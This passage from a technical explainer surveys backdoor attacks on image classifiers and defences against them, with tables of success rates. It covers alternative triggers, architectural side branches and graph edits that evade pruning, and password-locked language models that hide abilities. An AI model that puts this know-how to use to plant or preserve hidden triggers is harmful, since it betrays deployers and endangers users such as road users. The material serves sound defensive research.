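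The researchers then repaired some of the models. One method, BAN, retrains the network while disturbing its neurons. Another, NAD, retrains it to imitate the internal attention patterns of a clean network. The table gives the attack success rates after repair, in percent, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Training trigger | BAN: original | BAN: alternative | NAD: original | NAD: alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
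| White square | 11.73 | 80.88 | 8.92 | 63.38 |
| Blended picture | 9.44 | 87.48 | 7.86 | 79.11 |
| Warping | 8.58 | 81.96 | 10.37 | 68.06 |
| Separate pattern for each picture | 21.13 | 74.22 | 10.43 | 85.02 |

With ten classes, a rate near 10% is about chance, so both methods mostly disabled the original triggers. Abad and colleagues write in their introduction that alternative triggers still succeed more than 90% of the time after defences, but after these two methods they succeed between 63% and 87% of the time.

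They also tried unlearning, retraining the model on triggered pictures with the correct labels. This reduced the original trigger's success rate to close to chance, except when the trigger varied from picture to picture, but alternative triggers often still worked. Unlearning the alternative triggers instead was no better. On CIFAR-10, when the training trigger was the white square, the blended picture or the warping, the alternative triggers used for unlearning still succeeded more than 95% of the time, and so did newly found ones.

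Abad and colleagues conclude that a defence has to remove the region in feature space, but they don't build such a defence. The last layer's weights for class t point strongly along d, so their analysis suggests that a defence would have to weaken that link or stop the earlier layers from moving features in that direction. Working inside the network is not enough by itself, since BAN does so too.

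### Triggers inside red, green and blue

A search like this needs the model's weights. An attacker who controls the training data can instead plan for several triggers from the start and hide them in the colours that every photograph uses.

Xue, Ni and colleagues (2022), in *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks*, hid a separate trigger in each colour channel by making small, hard-to-see changes to the picture's frequency components. A deployer can't block any of these channels. In one version, each channel had its own target class. The success rates on CIFAR-10 were 93.04% for red, 95.09% for green and 93.95% for blue, and accuracy on clean pictures fell by 1.26 percentage points.

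In the other version, each altered training picture had a trigger in only one channel, and all of them had the same target class. With triggers in all three channels at test time, the attack succeeded 90.22% of the time. With a trigger in one channel, it succeeded about 25% of the time, which Xue and colleagues count as not activating the backdoor, although it is well above chance for ten classes. By their description, the model was never trained on a picture with all three triggers, the pattern that worked best.

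*Lilith* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack designed to produce this effect. The attacker alters a small share of the victim's training pictures but has no access to the victim's model, and develops the attack on a different model and different data. The attacker first designs one training trigger that brings the features of all triggered pictures close together, well inside the target region, then collects other patterns that bring features to the same place. Only those other patterns are used after deployment.

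A short calculation shows when such a pattern must work. Let γ be the target class's lead over the next-best class at the centre of the cluster. Suppose that moving a distance ρ in feature space changes any class score by at most Lρ. The gap between two scores then changes by at most 2Lρ, so the target class stays ahead as long as

$$\rho < \frac{\gamma}{2L}$$

Here ρ is the distance between the centre and a picture's features after the new pattern is applied. The condition includes no measure of how similar the two patterns look.

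With 1% of the training pictures altered, the unseen triggers succeeded 92.9% to 99.9% of the time across five datasets and five architectures, two of them vision transformers. Their success rate was never more than 3.5 percentage points below the training trigger's. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the unseen triggers succeeded 97.1% of the time and the training trigger 99.5%.

Feng and colleagues found that random new patterns from the limited family around the training trigger succeeded 75.0% of the time, and 93.5% when they kept only those with similar features. Patterns from outside the family succeeded 10.1% of the time, which is chance. So a backdoor doesn't make a model respond to any unusual pattern. These rates also depend on the attacker having built the training trigger to generalise. A deployer who marks bad data with a plain constant has no reason to build such a trigger, but an outside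 trainer might.

### Patterns that work without a backdoor

A pattern can make a model answer t without using a backdoor. Small, carefully chosen edits, known as adversarial perturbations, also change the answers of models that have no backdoor. Abad and colleagues tested the original triggers on clean models and got results close to chance, but they did not run their search on those models.

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) made that comparison in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*. They searched for one small change to the original trigger that would work on many pictures. They tested models that other researchers' methods had repaired and models that had never had a backdoor. The attacker knew the weights in one version, and in the other could only submit pictures and read the scores, with up to 10,000 queries for each picture. The table gives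 average success rates in percent.

| Network and pictures | Weights known: clean | Weights known: repaired | Queries only: clean | Queries only: repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.00 | 93.92 | 56.98 | 59.93 |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 39.76 | 71.04 | 14.02 | 40.81 |
| ResNet-18, German traffic signs | 53.33 | 67.14 | 50.87 | 61.81 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 68.80 | 85.15 | 43.60 | 51.04 |

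The repaired models were easier to fool in every row, which suggests that part of the backdoor remained. But most of the 93.92% in the first row would have occurred even without the backdoor. Abad and colleagues made a separate pattern for each picture, which is easier than finding one pattern for all of them, so their search would probably have worked well on clean CIFAR-10 models too.

Their partial answer is that their search follows the direction d, and its patterns move features further along d than an ordinary search for the target class does. But on ResNet-18, with the same limit on colour changes, the ordinary search succeeded at least as often for all twelve combinations of dataset and trigger. Also, d ends where the model predicts t, so any edit that produces that prediction is likely to move the features partly along d. Their experiments are good evidence that suppressing one trigger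 leaves others, but they don't show how many of those others result even partly from the backdoor.

Some triggers are patterns the model learned from ordinary training data. Reese and colleagues call these "natural Trojans" and give the example of a model that associates cows with grassy backgrounds. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) gives an example from ImageNet, where a small change to a picture is enough to make a model answer "tennis ball". It argues that, without strong assumptions about the data, a planted trigger is not fundamentally different from a feature that was already there.

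*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) used 100 pictures to construct patterns that worked on three ordinary ImageNet models. The patterns also worked on models with other architectures, which suggests that the shared dataset is a cause. *Statistical Adversaries* (Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski, 2026) searched ImageNet itself for patterns strongly linked to particular labels and used statistical controls to discard chance correlations. The remaining patterns changed models' predictions in predictable ways. Their effects were more targeted than those of general image damage and carried over to different architectures.

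Neither closing a fourth channel nor removing a backdoor stops patterns of this kind from working. They matter here mainly because a deployer who finds one in the colour channels could easily mistake it for a remnant of the planted trigger.

### If the original trigger was in a fourth channel

None of these studies used a trigger in a separate channel, so their success rates don't carry over directly. Some of the answer can be worked out from the first layer, though. Write its output as

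$$z = A x + B r + b$$

where A holds the weights for the colours, B holds the weights for the fourth channel, r is that channel's contents, and b is the bias. With the channel closed, r is always v. The training trigger r* would have changed the output by B(r* − v), and a change δ to the photograph changes it by Aδ. A user can therefore imitate the trigger exactly by finding a δ such that

$$A\delta = B(r^* - v)$$

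and every colour value stays within its permitted range. Everything after the first layer would then receive the same numbers as if the trigger were present. Pruning removes B but leaves A and the later layers as they were, so it doesn't make the imitation any harder than padding does.

Whether such a δ exists depends on the architecture. For the convolutional layer with 64 filters and a 224 × 224 picture, the user controls 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 colour values but would have to match 802,816 sums. With so many more equations than unknowns, an exact match will usually be impossible.

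In ViT-B/16, the first layer turns each patch's 768 colour values into 768 numbers. If the matrix A for one patch is invertible, the equation has exactly one solution for any trigger:

$$\delta = A^{-1}B(r^* - v)$$

If the trigger sets the whole fourth channel to 1, the solution is the same for every patch, so the alternative trigger is a single 16 × 16 tile repeated across the photograph. But the tile might require a brightness change of 25, which no picture can contain because its colour values must stay between 0 and 1.

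Training probably makes that obstacle larger. A fourth channel has its own weights, and the network can learn the trigger most easily by making some of them large. In the one-pixel filter with a trigger weight of 5.0, switching on the trigger raises the sum by 5.0, while the three colours together can change it by at most 0.7. The network also trained on many ordinary photographs, correctly labelled and with the channel at its neutral value, which discourages it from linking the behaviour to anything common in photographs. A user who tries colour patterns at random would probably do no better than Feng and colleagues did with patterns from outside their family.

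There are also reasons to expect some overlap. The first layer adds the fourth channel's contribution to that of the colours, and all the later layers are shared. Those layers still link the trigger's features to the behaviour. An imitation doesn't have to be exact, as the 90% response at 60% of the distance shows. Ordinary training photographs also don't include the strange patterns that a search produces, so the network isn't trained to ignore them. This parallels the language models in which unfamiliar prompts produced a similar internal effect.

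An alternative trigger seems less likely to exist for a fourth-channel backdoor than for one triggered by a white square in the photograph, particularly in a convolutional network with large trigger weights. This is a judgement based on the network's structure, and nobody has measured it.

Closing a border gives weaker protection, because the same filters also process the photograph, and a user can draw the border's pattern inside the photograph without any search. Moving a trigger often weakens it, but the deployer can't assume that it will.

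### Testing a closed model for what remains

A deployer can test for alternative triggers by searching for them in the pixels that users control. A deployer who planted the trigger has an advantage over an outside attacker, because the deployer has both the trigger and the original four-channel model.

The test also needs a comparison model that never had the trigger. For the road signs, the trainer could use the same architecture and photographs, but correct the labels in the doubtful batch or leave it out, and keep the fourth channel at its neutral value throughout. Since both models learn from nearly the same pictures, they should share most of the natural patterns, and comparing the models largely cancels those patterns out.

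The deployer then looks for one pattern δ that works on many photographs:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \sum_{x} \log P_t(x+\delta,\; v) \qquad \text{with every value of } \delta \text{ between } -\varepsilon \text{ and } \varepsilon$$

Here ε limits how much any colour value can change, and the search keeps x + δ within the normal colour range. To look for stickers and squares, the deployer can run a second search that allows any colours but only in a small patch. In both cases, the deployer should find the pattern using one set of photographs and measure its success rate on another, leaving out pictures that already belong to class t. The road-sign behaviour applies only to stop signs, so the deployer should use pictures of stop signs, with "speed limit" as the target.

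Several details affect whether the test would notice anything:

- The search should start from many different points, because each start can lead to a different pattern.
- Some searches should also follow the backdoor's own direction. The deployer can compute d by running the original model on the same photographs with r* and with v in the fourth channel.
- For a vision transformer, the tile from the equation above is a natural starting point, after cutting its values down to the permitted range.
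- The deployer should try several values of ε. Zhu and colleagues found that nearly every search on the repaired models succeeded once the limit was loose enough, and a clean model may well fail then too. The informative values are those at which the comparison model mostly resists.

The result to report is the difference between the two models' rates under the same search. If the search succeeded on 71% of pictures with the closed model and 40% with the comparison model, as in the TinyImageNet row above, the 31-point difference would be good evidence of a remaining backdoor. Rates of 94% and 85% would be harder to interpret, because two clean models from separate training runs might also differ by several points. The random choice of pictures adds less uncertainty. With 1,000 test pictures for each model, it gives the difference a standard error of only about 1.4 points. Training three or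 four comparison models would show how much clean models vary between training runs.

In a user study by Sun and colleagues, volunteers with basic knowledge of machine learning used the researchers' tool to construct patches for models from the IARPA programme. The patches succeeded 97% of the time on models with a backdoor and 6% of the time on clean ones, which is an example of a clear result. Patches may separate backdoored models from clean ones better than faint changes across the whole picture do, although the original triggers in this study were also patches, which would have helped.

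Zhu and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no search, the backdoor existence coefficient. It compares how a model responds internally to triggered pictures before and after repair, with 0 for a clean model and 1 for the unrepaired one. It doesn't suit a model with a closed channel, because the trigger never reaches that model and there is no triggered response to compare.

A deployer who can't train a comparison model can run the same search for every class and check whether the target class is unusually easy to reach. This is less reliable, since some classes, like the tennis ball, are easy to reach without a backdoor. Reese and colleagues say that searching for triggers takes a lot of computation, but that it was arguably the most successful way of detecting backdoors in their programme's competitions.

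A search that finds no working trigger is weaker evidence than the proof for the closed channel, because it covers only the patterns it reached within its limits on size and time. A user who searches longer might find a trigger that it missed.

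## What helps against a trigger in ordinary pixels?

If the trigger is in the photograph itself, the deployer can't block its pathway without blocking the photograph too. The deployer can instead alter every picture to try to disrupt the trigger, or alter the model so that it stops responding to the trigger. Some of these defences are also called "padding" and "pruning", but they work differently from internal padding and first-layer pruning, and they are supported by experiments rather than a proof.

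### Moving the trigger

A network that has learned a trigger in one place may not respond to it a few pixels away. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 pictures, some of which had a 3 × 3 square of black and grey pixels in one corner. The square triggered the attack on every test picture when it was in that corner, but on fewer than half when the researchers moved it by two or three pixels.

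They also varied the brightness of the grey pixels, which was originally 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. Darker pixels made the trigger much less reliable, but lighter ones worked about as well as the original. Perhaps the networks had learned to respond to the contrast between black and grey, which lighter pixels increase.

Li and colleagues used this weakness to build two defences that need little computation. One flips each picture left to right, which moves a corner trigger to the opposite side. The other, ShrinkPad, shrinks the picture and places it at random on a black canvas of the original size. A 32 × 32 picture shrunk to 28 × 28, for example, fits in 5 × 5 = 25 positions, and only one of them puts the trigger back in its original corner. Shrinking also blurs the trigger.

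The table gives attack success rates for ResNet-34, in percent. The faint square is the solid one at 20% strength.

| Trigger | No defence | Flip | Shrink by 2 pixels | Shrink by 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid square | 100.0 | 0.8 | 14.9 | 1.5 |
| Faint square | 100.0 | 0.8 | 18.2 | 1.8 |
| Symmetrical pattern | 98.7 | 98.8 | 24.2 | 4.8 |
| Solid square, moved in training | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
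| Faint square, moved in training | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Symmetrical pattern, moved in training | 96.4 | 97.3 | 97.4 | 98.7 |

Flipping had no effect on the symmetrical pattern, which looks the same in a mirror. Flipping is also a poor choice for traffic signs, because a mirrored "turn left" sign means "turn right". It reduced clean accuracy by less than one percentage point, while shrinking by four pixels reduced it more. With the solid square, shrinking lowered clean accuracy from 94.1% to 91.4% on ResNet-34 and from 91.9% to 87.6% on VGG-19.

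Changing the colours was much less effective than moving the trigger. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, a longer account of the same research, describes adding random noise to every picture. At the highest noise level, ResNet-34's clean accuracy fell to 36.4%, but the solid square trigger still worked every time. Random shifts in hue, contrast, brightness and saturation also left nearly all the triggers working.

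Internal padding always gives the same result, but ShrinkPad makes a new random choice for each upload, so a user can simply try again. With one chance in 25 each time, 50 uploads of the same picture would return the trigger to its corner at least once with probability

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{24}{25}\right)^{50} \approx 0.87$$

The network might still not recognise the shrunken trigger there. But a deployer who relies on random placement should limit repeated attempts.

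### Training the trigger to survive

The lower half of the table gives results for an attacker who prepares for the defence. Li and colleagues flipped each triggered picture at random, then shrank and padded it by a random amount, up to four pixels, before training on it. The network therefore learned to recognise the trigger in many positions and at several sizes, and the defences stopped working.

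*Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* adds that the attack's success rate fell steeply once the defence shrank pictures by more than the four pixels the attacker had trained for. The deployer's advantage is only temporary, since the attacker can train for more shrinking too. Heavier shrinking also removes more detail from honest users' pictures.

Li and colleagues printed pictures containing a trigger and photographed them from near and far. The ordinary backdoor failed on these photographs, while the one trained with moved triggers worked on all of them. Some backdoors get this training without anyone planning it. Gu and colleagues' yellow note worked on a real stop sign, probably because the signs in their training pictures already varied in size and angle. ShrinkPad would therefore probably do little against a sticker on a road sign.

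The network could also learn the canvas's black edges as a trigger if only the triggered pictures had them in training. To rule this out, the researchers applied the same random changes to the clean training pictures when they tested the stronger attack. A deployer who doesn't know how a model was trained can't rule it out, and in the worst case ShrinkPad would add the trigger to every request. If a model uses a fixed border, the service should do any random shrinking inside the photograph's area before it writes the border.

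### Pruning units that stay quiet

*Fine-Pruning* starts from the idea that a backdoor occupies spare capacity. In the last convolutional layer, some units respond to the trigger but hardly ever to clean pictures. A defender can look for them without knowing the trigger:

1. Run clean pictures through the model and record each unit's average output.
2. Remove the units one at a time, starting with the quietest, and measure clean accuracy after each removal.
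3. Stop when clean accuracy has fallen by a chosen amount.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean pictures.

At first, pruning removes units that neither clean nor triggered inputs activate, so nothing changes. Then it reaches the backdoor's units, and the attack success rate drops sharply. In three test models, this happened once pruning had removed 68% to 82% of the layer's units. Further pruning starts to damage ordinary performance.

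The method combines pruning with fine-tuning because each makes up for a weakness in the other. Clean pictures don't activate the backdoor's units, so fine-tuning alone barely changes their weights and often leaves the backdoor in place. Pruning alone fails against an attacker who expects it. To show this, the researchers pruned a clean network themselves, trained the backdoor into the remaining units, and then put the removed units back as decoys. A defender who prunes this network removes the decoys first. In the face-recognition model, the backdoor kept working until clean accuracy had dropped below 23%. But the backdoor now used units that also respond to ordinary faces, so fine-tuning on clean faces changed their weights, and the attack success rate fell to zero.

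For ordinary backdoors, the full method reduced attack success from 100% to 0% in face recognition and from 77% to 2% in speech recognition, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean inputs. In the traffic-sign model, attack success fell only from 99% to 29%. That attack was easier to carry out because any wrong answer counted as a success.

These results date from 2018, and later tests were less favourable. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* left out the fine-tuning step because even a single pass through the data could revive the backdoor. Without fine-tuning, the method cut the solid square's success rate to below 1% on both networks. But against the symmetrical pattern, VGG-19's accuracy on clean images fell from 91.3% to 72.6%, and on ResNet-34 the trigger still worked 18.9% of the time.

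First-layer pruning requires neither this search nor clean pictures, and the deployer can check the result exactly. After fine-pruning, a defender without the trigger can measure accuracy on clean pictures but can't tell whether the backdoor is gone.

### Pruning channels that react too strongly

Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, choose what to prune from the weights alone. A small trigger can change the model's answer only if something inside the network reacts strongly to a small change in the picture. The Lipschitz constant measures this. For a channel whose output is g(x), it is the smallest number L such that

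$$\lVert g(x) - g(x') \rVert \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

for every pair of pictures x and x'. A channel here means the output of one filter, in any layer, and not an input channel such as red.

Calculating L exactly is hard in a deep network, so Zheng and colleagues use an upper bound, which multiplies together one number for each layer. Channels in the same layer share the numbers from all earlier layers. To compare them, it's enough to compare σ, which measures how much a channel's own weights can amplify their input. (In mathematical terms, it is the largest singular value of the weights, arranged as a matrix.) The method removes channel k if

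$$\sigma_k > \mu + u\,s$$

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of σ in that layer, and u is a number the defender chooses.

The one-pixel filter with colour weights of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.4 and a trigger weight of 5.0 has a σ of 5.02, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. If the other filters in the layer have σ values around 0.5, this method deletes the whole filter, including its colour weights. First-layer pruning deletes only the trigger weight, which leaves a filter with a σ of 0.46 that still processes colour.

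The method takes 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the average success rate of seven attacks from 98.72% to 2.81%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.03% to 93.36%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, attack success fell from 97.47% to 1.89% and clean accuracy from 63.43% to 62.39%. The hardest attack, which makes a different trigger for each picture, still succeeded about 9% to 10% of the time.

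The choice of u matters. Zheng and colleagues used 3 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for Tiny ImageNet. The best value for VGG-16 was about 9, which didn't work for the other networks. The researchers generally recommend 3 to 4, but a deployer with no triggered pictures can't check whether that is low enough.

The threshold also has a blind spot that follows from simple algebra. Suppose a share q of a layer's channels all have the same high σ and the rest all have the same low one. The high channels then lie

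$$\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

standard deviations above the mean. With q = 0.1, this is exactly 3, so at u = 3 the method removes nothing if a tenth or more of the channels are equally extreme. The outliers raise the very average and spread that they have to exceed. The method therefore suits backdoors that depend on a few unusual channels, not ones that spread across a layer.

### Finding and repairing suspicious pictures

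A service can also try to remove the trigger from the picture without changing the model. The simplest way is to pass every upload through an auto-encoder, a network trained to compress a picture and rebuild it. The network learns to rebuild ordinary content and tends to lose small, unusual details such as a trigger.

In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, an auto-encoder reduced the solid-square trigger's success rate to 2.1% on VGG-19 and 2.7% on ResNet-34. Because the auto-encoder also rebuilds clean images, it lowered clean accuracy by 5.5 and 6.6 points, more than ShrinkPad did. It was less effective against a noise-like trigger calculated to fool the network, which still worked 11.6% of the time on VGG-19 and 4.5% on ResNet-34.

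A more selective approach is to look for the trigger first and repair only that region. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes CLIPGuard, a system that does this for CLIP. CLIP turns a picture into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and compares it with the embeddings of captions. A trigger pulls the picture's embedding towards the attacker's caption.

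CLIPGuard divides the picture into a grid, typically 8 × 8, covers one cell at a time and measures how far the embedding moves. It then outlines the objects in the most sensitive cells. It fills in each outlined region s with plausible background, and calculates

$$\text{score}(s) = \alpha\,\Delta e_s + \beta\,\Delta \mathrm{Sim}_s$$

Here Δe is the distance the embedding moves when the region is removed, ΔSim is the average drop in similarity to the captions that best matched the original picture, and α and β are weights. If the score exceeds a threshold, the region is treated as a trigger, and the model receives the repaired picture.

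Like a trigger, the main subject of a clean photograph has a large effect on the embedding. For example, covering a dog's face changes CLIP's embedding of the picture. The threshold has to separate such regions from triggers, and it may flag a harmless region or miss a trigger.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy give no rates for false alarms or missed triggers, but we can work out a minimum for the first and a maximum for the second from their other figures. In one test, with pictures of ten kinds of object and a visible patch as the trigger, clean accuracy fell from 91.13% to 86.34%. CLIPGuard can only turn a right answer into a wrong one by altering the picture, so it must have altered at least 4.79% of clean pictures. At that rate, 10,000 honest uploads would produce at least 479 false alarms. The attack success rate in the same test fell from 98.18% to 2.90%. If the triggers CLIPGuard misses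 still work 98.18% of the time, it missed at most about 3% of them.

Across four older kinds of attack on these pictures, average attack success fell from 98.41% to 3.22% and average clean accuracy fell from 90.04% to 83.95%. Results were similar for three newer attacks, one of which misleads CLIP with words printed in the picture instead of a backdoor. CLIPGuard reduced that attack's success rate from 95.34% to 4.98%, so cleaning the input can also help when the model has no backdoor. A service that reads signs would have to make sure that the defence doesn't paint over the words on them.

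The results on a second dataset, a subset of ImageNet with ten classes meant to be easy, deserve more caution. Clean accuracy was only 56% to 62% even without the defence. For one attack, two tables also give different clean accuracies with the defence, 52.37% and 58.37%.

The defence needs no access to the model's weights, but it has to run the model many times for each picture. On a fast graphics card, it took 0.16 seconds per picture on the first set and 0.95 seconds on the second.

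### How these defences did in later comparisons

Researchers usually test a new defence on a limited choice of attacks, networks and datasets. In *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues used much more varied conditions to test sixteen defences that repair the model. They combined eight attacks, three datasets, four network architectures and three proportions of altered training pictures. They also varied how many clean pictures the defender had, from 2 to 100 per class, and ran 122,236 experiments.

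No newer pruning method improved on fine-pruning's median performance. Zheng and colleagues' method came close, but it varied much more in its effect on clean accuracy and did particularly badly on the EfficientNet architecture. Both methods had a low median attack success rate and a long tail of cases in which the backdoor survived. Two retraining methods, FT-SAM and SAU, stopped the triggers more consistently but reduced clean accuracy somewhat more. Retraining methods in general also deteriorated more than pruning when clean pictures were scarce.

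Dunnett and colleagues also measured whether the repaired model gives a triggered picture its correct label, which the attack success rate doesn't cover. If the model stops labelling a stop sign with a sticker as "speed limit" but now labels it "warning", the attack has failed by that measure, but the car still doesn't stop. Even the best defences were inconsistent at restoring the correct label.

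A defender who doesn't have the trigger can't measure the attack success rate or this recovery, so they can't use them to choose settings such as u. Someone who planted the trigger can measure both, but only for that trigger.

Published figures for the same defence can also differ widely. When Zheng and colleagues tested fine-pruning against an attack called Trojan on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, the trigger still worked 86.43% of the time. With the same attack, network and dataset, Yang, Xu and colleagues report 3.43% in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*. Differences in details such as the choice of clean pictures and the amount of pruning probably explain the gap. A deployer can't assume that a published rate will hold for another model.

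Yang and colleagues presented their own defence at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026. It first looks for the attacker's target class by briefly training a copy of the model to get clean pictures wrong. The copy loses its ordinary knowledge faster than it loses the backdoor, so the class it still favours is the likely target. This method identified the right class in all their tests.

The defence then retrains the model so that clean pictures from other classes stay well away from the target class. For each such picture, it adds a penalty of

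$$\max\left(0,\; z_t - \max_{j \ne t} z_j + 3\right)$$

where z is the model's raw score for a class and t is the target class. If the target class scores 4 and the best other class scores 6, the penalty is 4 − 6 + 3 = 1. It disappears once the gap reaches 3. A trigger then has to raise the target's score much further to change the answer. Finally, the method finds the features whose weights for the target class changed most in this retraining, removes them from the last layer, and fine-tunes the model briefly.

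On CIFAR-10, the new method reduced the average success rate of nine attacks from 96.80% to 0.53%, and clean accuracy from 95.55% to 95.03%. In the same tests, fine-pruning left an average attack success rate of 24.64% and had no effect on one attack. On ImageNet pictures, the new method reduced attack success from 94.18% to 0.68% and clean accuracy from 82.50% to 82.26%. It also worked on a vision transformer. For two attacks on CIFAR-10, ten clean pictures were enough to cut the attack success rate to about 0.5%, though more pictures gave better clean accuracy.

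This defence has the strongest results of any described here, but they come from its designers, and Dunnett and colleagues' evaluation predates it. If Abad and colleagues' analysis is right, the defence might also weaken alternative triggers, because it partly cuts the link between the backdoor's features and the target class. Yang and colleagues tested it with the original triggers, so it isn't yet known whether alternative triggers fail too.

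Their tests also included a backdoor that stays dormant until someone prunes the model. Removing half the weights raised its success rate from 0.40% to 99.99%, and the new defence brought it down to 1.54%. General-purpose pruning can therefore activate a backdoor as well as remove one. Exact first-layer pruning can't activate one, because the pruned model gives the same outputs as the padded one.

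### Comparing the defences

Of these defences, only the two that block a pathway have an exact guarantee, and both require the deployer to know where the trigger enters. The table lists accuracy losses in percentage points, as measured in the experiments above.

| Defence | Must the deployer know where the trigger is? | Clean pictures needed? | Cost | Exact guarantee? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal padding | Yes | No | Very little computation | Yes, for anything in the closed pathway |
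| First-layer pruning | Yes, and it must have its own input channel | No | One edit to the weights | Yes, if no part of the input bypasses the first layer |
| Random shrinking and padding | No | No | 2.5 to 4.3 points of accuracy | No |
| Fine-pruning | No | Yes | Minutes of retraining; accuracy loss varies widely | No |
| Pruning sensitive channels | No | No | A few seconds; about 1 point on average | No |
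| Auto-encoder | No | Yes, to train it | About half an hour of training; 4.7 to 6.6 points | No |
| CLIPGuard | No | No, but the thresholds need setting | 0.16 to 0.95 seconds per picture; 3 to 6 points on average | No |
| Logit-margin repulsion | No | Yes, but very few | Brief retraining; 0.2 to 0.5 points on average | No |

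## Can someone who holds or supplied the model get round these defences?

Internal padding and first-layer pruning are meant to defend against users who can only submit pictures to a service. Someone who holds the model file isn't limited to submitting pictures, and the supplier who built the model can design the trigger to work despite both measures.

### Running a private copy

A user with the file can leave out the padding code and call f(x, r) with anything they like in the fourth channel.

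First-layer pruning is harder to undo because the pruned file no longer contains the weights that process the channel. This helps only if the user can't get the original model. If the deployer pruned a public model, the user can download the unpruned version.

Even if the original is private, the later layers still contain their learned response to the trigger. Suppose the trigger set the whole fourth channel to 1 and the neutral value was 0. Away from the picture's edges, it added a fixed number to each filter's sum, equal to the total of that filter's deleted weights. In the layer with 64 filters, pruning deletes 3,136 weights, but the trigger's effect over most of the picture consists of only 64 numbers, one per filter. In ViT-B/16 it consists of 768. A user with examples of the hidden behaviour could train new first-layer weights to supply those numbers, and the later layers might then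 respond as before. A trigger with a detailed pattern would probably be harder to reproduce.

This matters little for the road signs, because someone who trains a private copy to misclassify stop signs affects only that copy. It matters more if the trigger unlocks something valuable, such as a locked model's normal accuracy or the hazardous biology knowledge that Lee and colleagues tied to a reserved token.

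### How quickly hidden behaviour comes back

The closest evidence on relearning comes from language models. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then fine-tuned these models without the password to see how many good examples would restore the hidden ability.

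On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single example was often enough to recover most of the ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, it took a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a multiple-choice answer gives the model less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise. An image classifier also picks one answer from a list, so the MMLU result may better predict how a road-sign model would behave.

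Recovery was also weaker when the examples were often wrong or the model couldn't imitate them well, however many there were. But unlocking one ability could also unlock others, even ones behind different passwords. So a deployer who hides several behaviours behind separate channels shouldn't assume that a user has to recover each one separately.

No one appears to have published an experiment that measures how many examples are needed to restore the behaviour after an image model's trigger channel is pruned. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) tested a related question, how well later layers retain a backdoor. The researchers planted backdoors in the final layers of image classifiers, then retrained those layers on about 500 clean CIFAR-10 pictures. After 20 passes through the pictures, the trigger still worked at least 99% of the time on a small convolutional network and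 a vision transformer. On ResNet-18, its success rate fell from 93.5% to 40.3% with CIFAR-10 and from 80.4% to 3.1% with pictures of house numbers.

Nothing blocked the trigger from entering those models, so the experiment doesn't measure relearning. It does suggest that a short round of clean training may not erase what the later layers have learned about the trigger. Before releasing pruned weights, the deployer could test relearning by taking the pruned model and a comparison model that never had the trigger, and fine-tuning both on the same few examples of the triggered behaviour. If the pruned model learns the behaviour much faster, its later layers still contain something useful to an attacker.

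### A second route from the input

A supplier doesn't need to restore anything, because the supplier decides how the network is wired. First-layer pruning works only if everything in the trigger pathway passes through the pruned weights. A network with a second route has the form

$$f(x, r) = F\big(Ax + Br + b,\; h(x, r)\big)$$

where Ax + Br + b is the first layer's output, as before, F is the rest of the network, and h is a side branch that reads the input directly. Pruning removes Br, the fourth channel's contribution, and leaves h alone. What happens next depends on what the branch reads and on how the deployer closed the channel.

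| What the branch reads | Internal padding | First-layer weights set to zero, no padding | Weights deleted, three-channel input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth channel | Trigger blocked | Trigger still works | Trigger blocked, probably with an error |
| Ordinary pixels | Trigger still works | Trigger still works | Trigger still works |
| The model's own answer | Trigger still works | Trigger still works | Trigger still works |

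The equality check between the padded and pruned models would not reveal a branch that reads ordinary pixels, because both models contain the branch and test pictures do not activate it.

Such branches are hard to remove by training. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, the researchers discarded all the weights of a network with a side branch and retrained it from scratch on photographs of faces. This removed backdoors stored in weights, but the side branch survived because it has no weights to reset, and the trigger cut the new model's accuracy to about an eighth. In the examples shown, the model labelled every triggered face as Will Smith. The attacker could not choose that label, because this kind of branch disrupts the network without being tailored to its new weights.

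The trigger can also be nearly invisible. In *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2024) added a branch to ResNet-18 that responds to a pattern spread over the whole picture. The pattern changes each colour value by at most 1 on a scale from 0 to 255.

A supplier can add a branch to a finished model as well. Many systems store a model as a computation graph, a list of operations and the connections between them. *ShadowLogic* (Wickens, Schulz and Bonner, 2024) describes how the security firm HiddenLayer edited such a graph for a ResNet without retraining the model. The edited model labelled all eleven test pictures with a red square as a tench, a kind of fish, while the original model labelled them correctly. This was a company's demonstration on chosen pictures, so it gives no general success rate.

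In another of their examples, an object detector stopped reporting a person whenever it also detected a cup. The branch that causes this reads the detector's results rather than the raw picture. Its trigger is an everyday scene, and no input channel carries it separately.

### Why reading the code may not be enough

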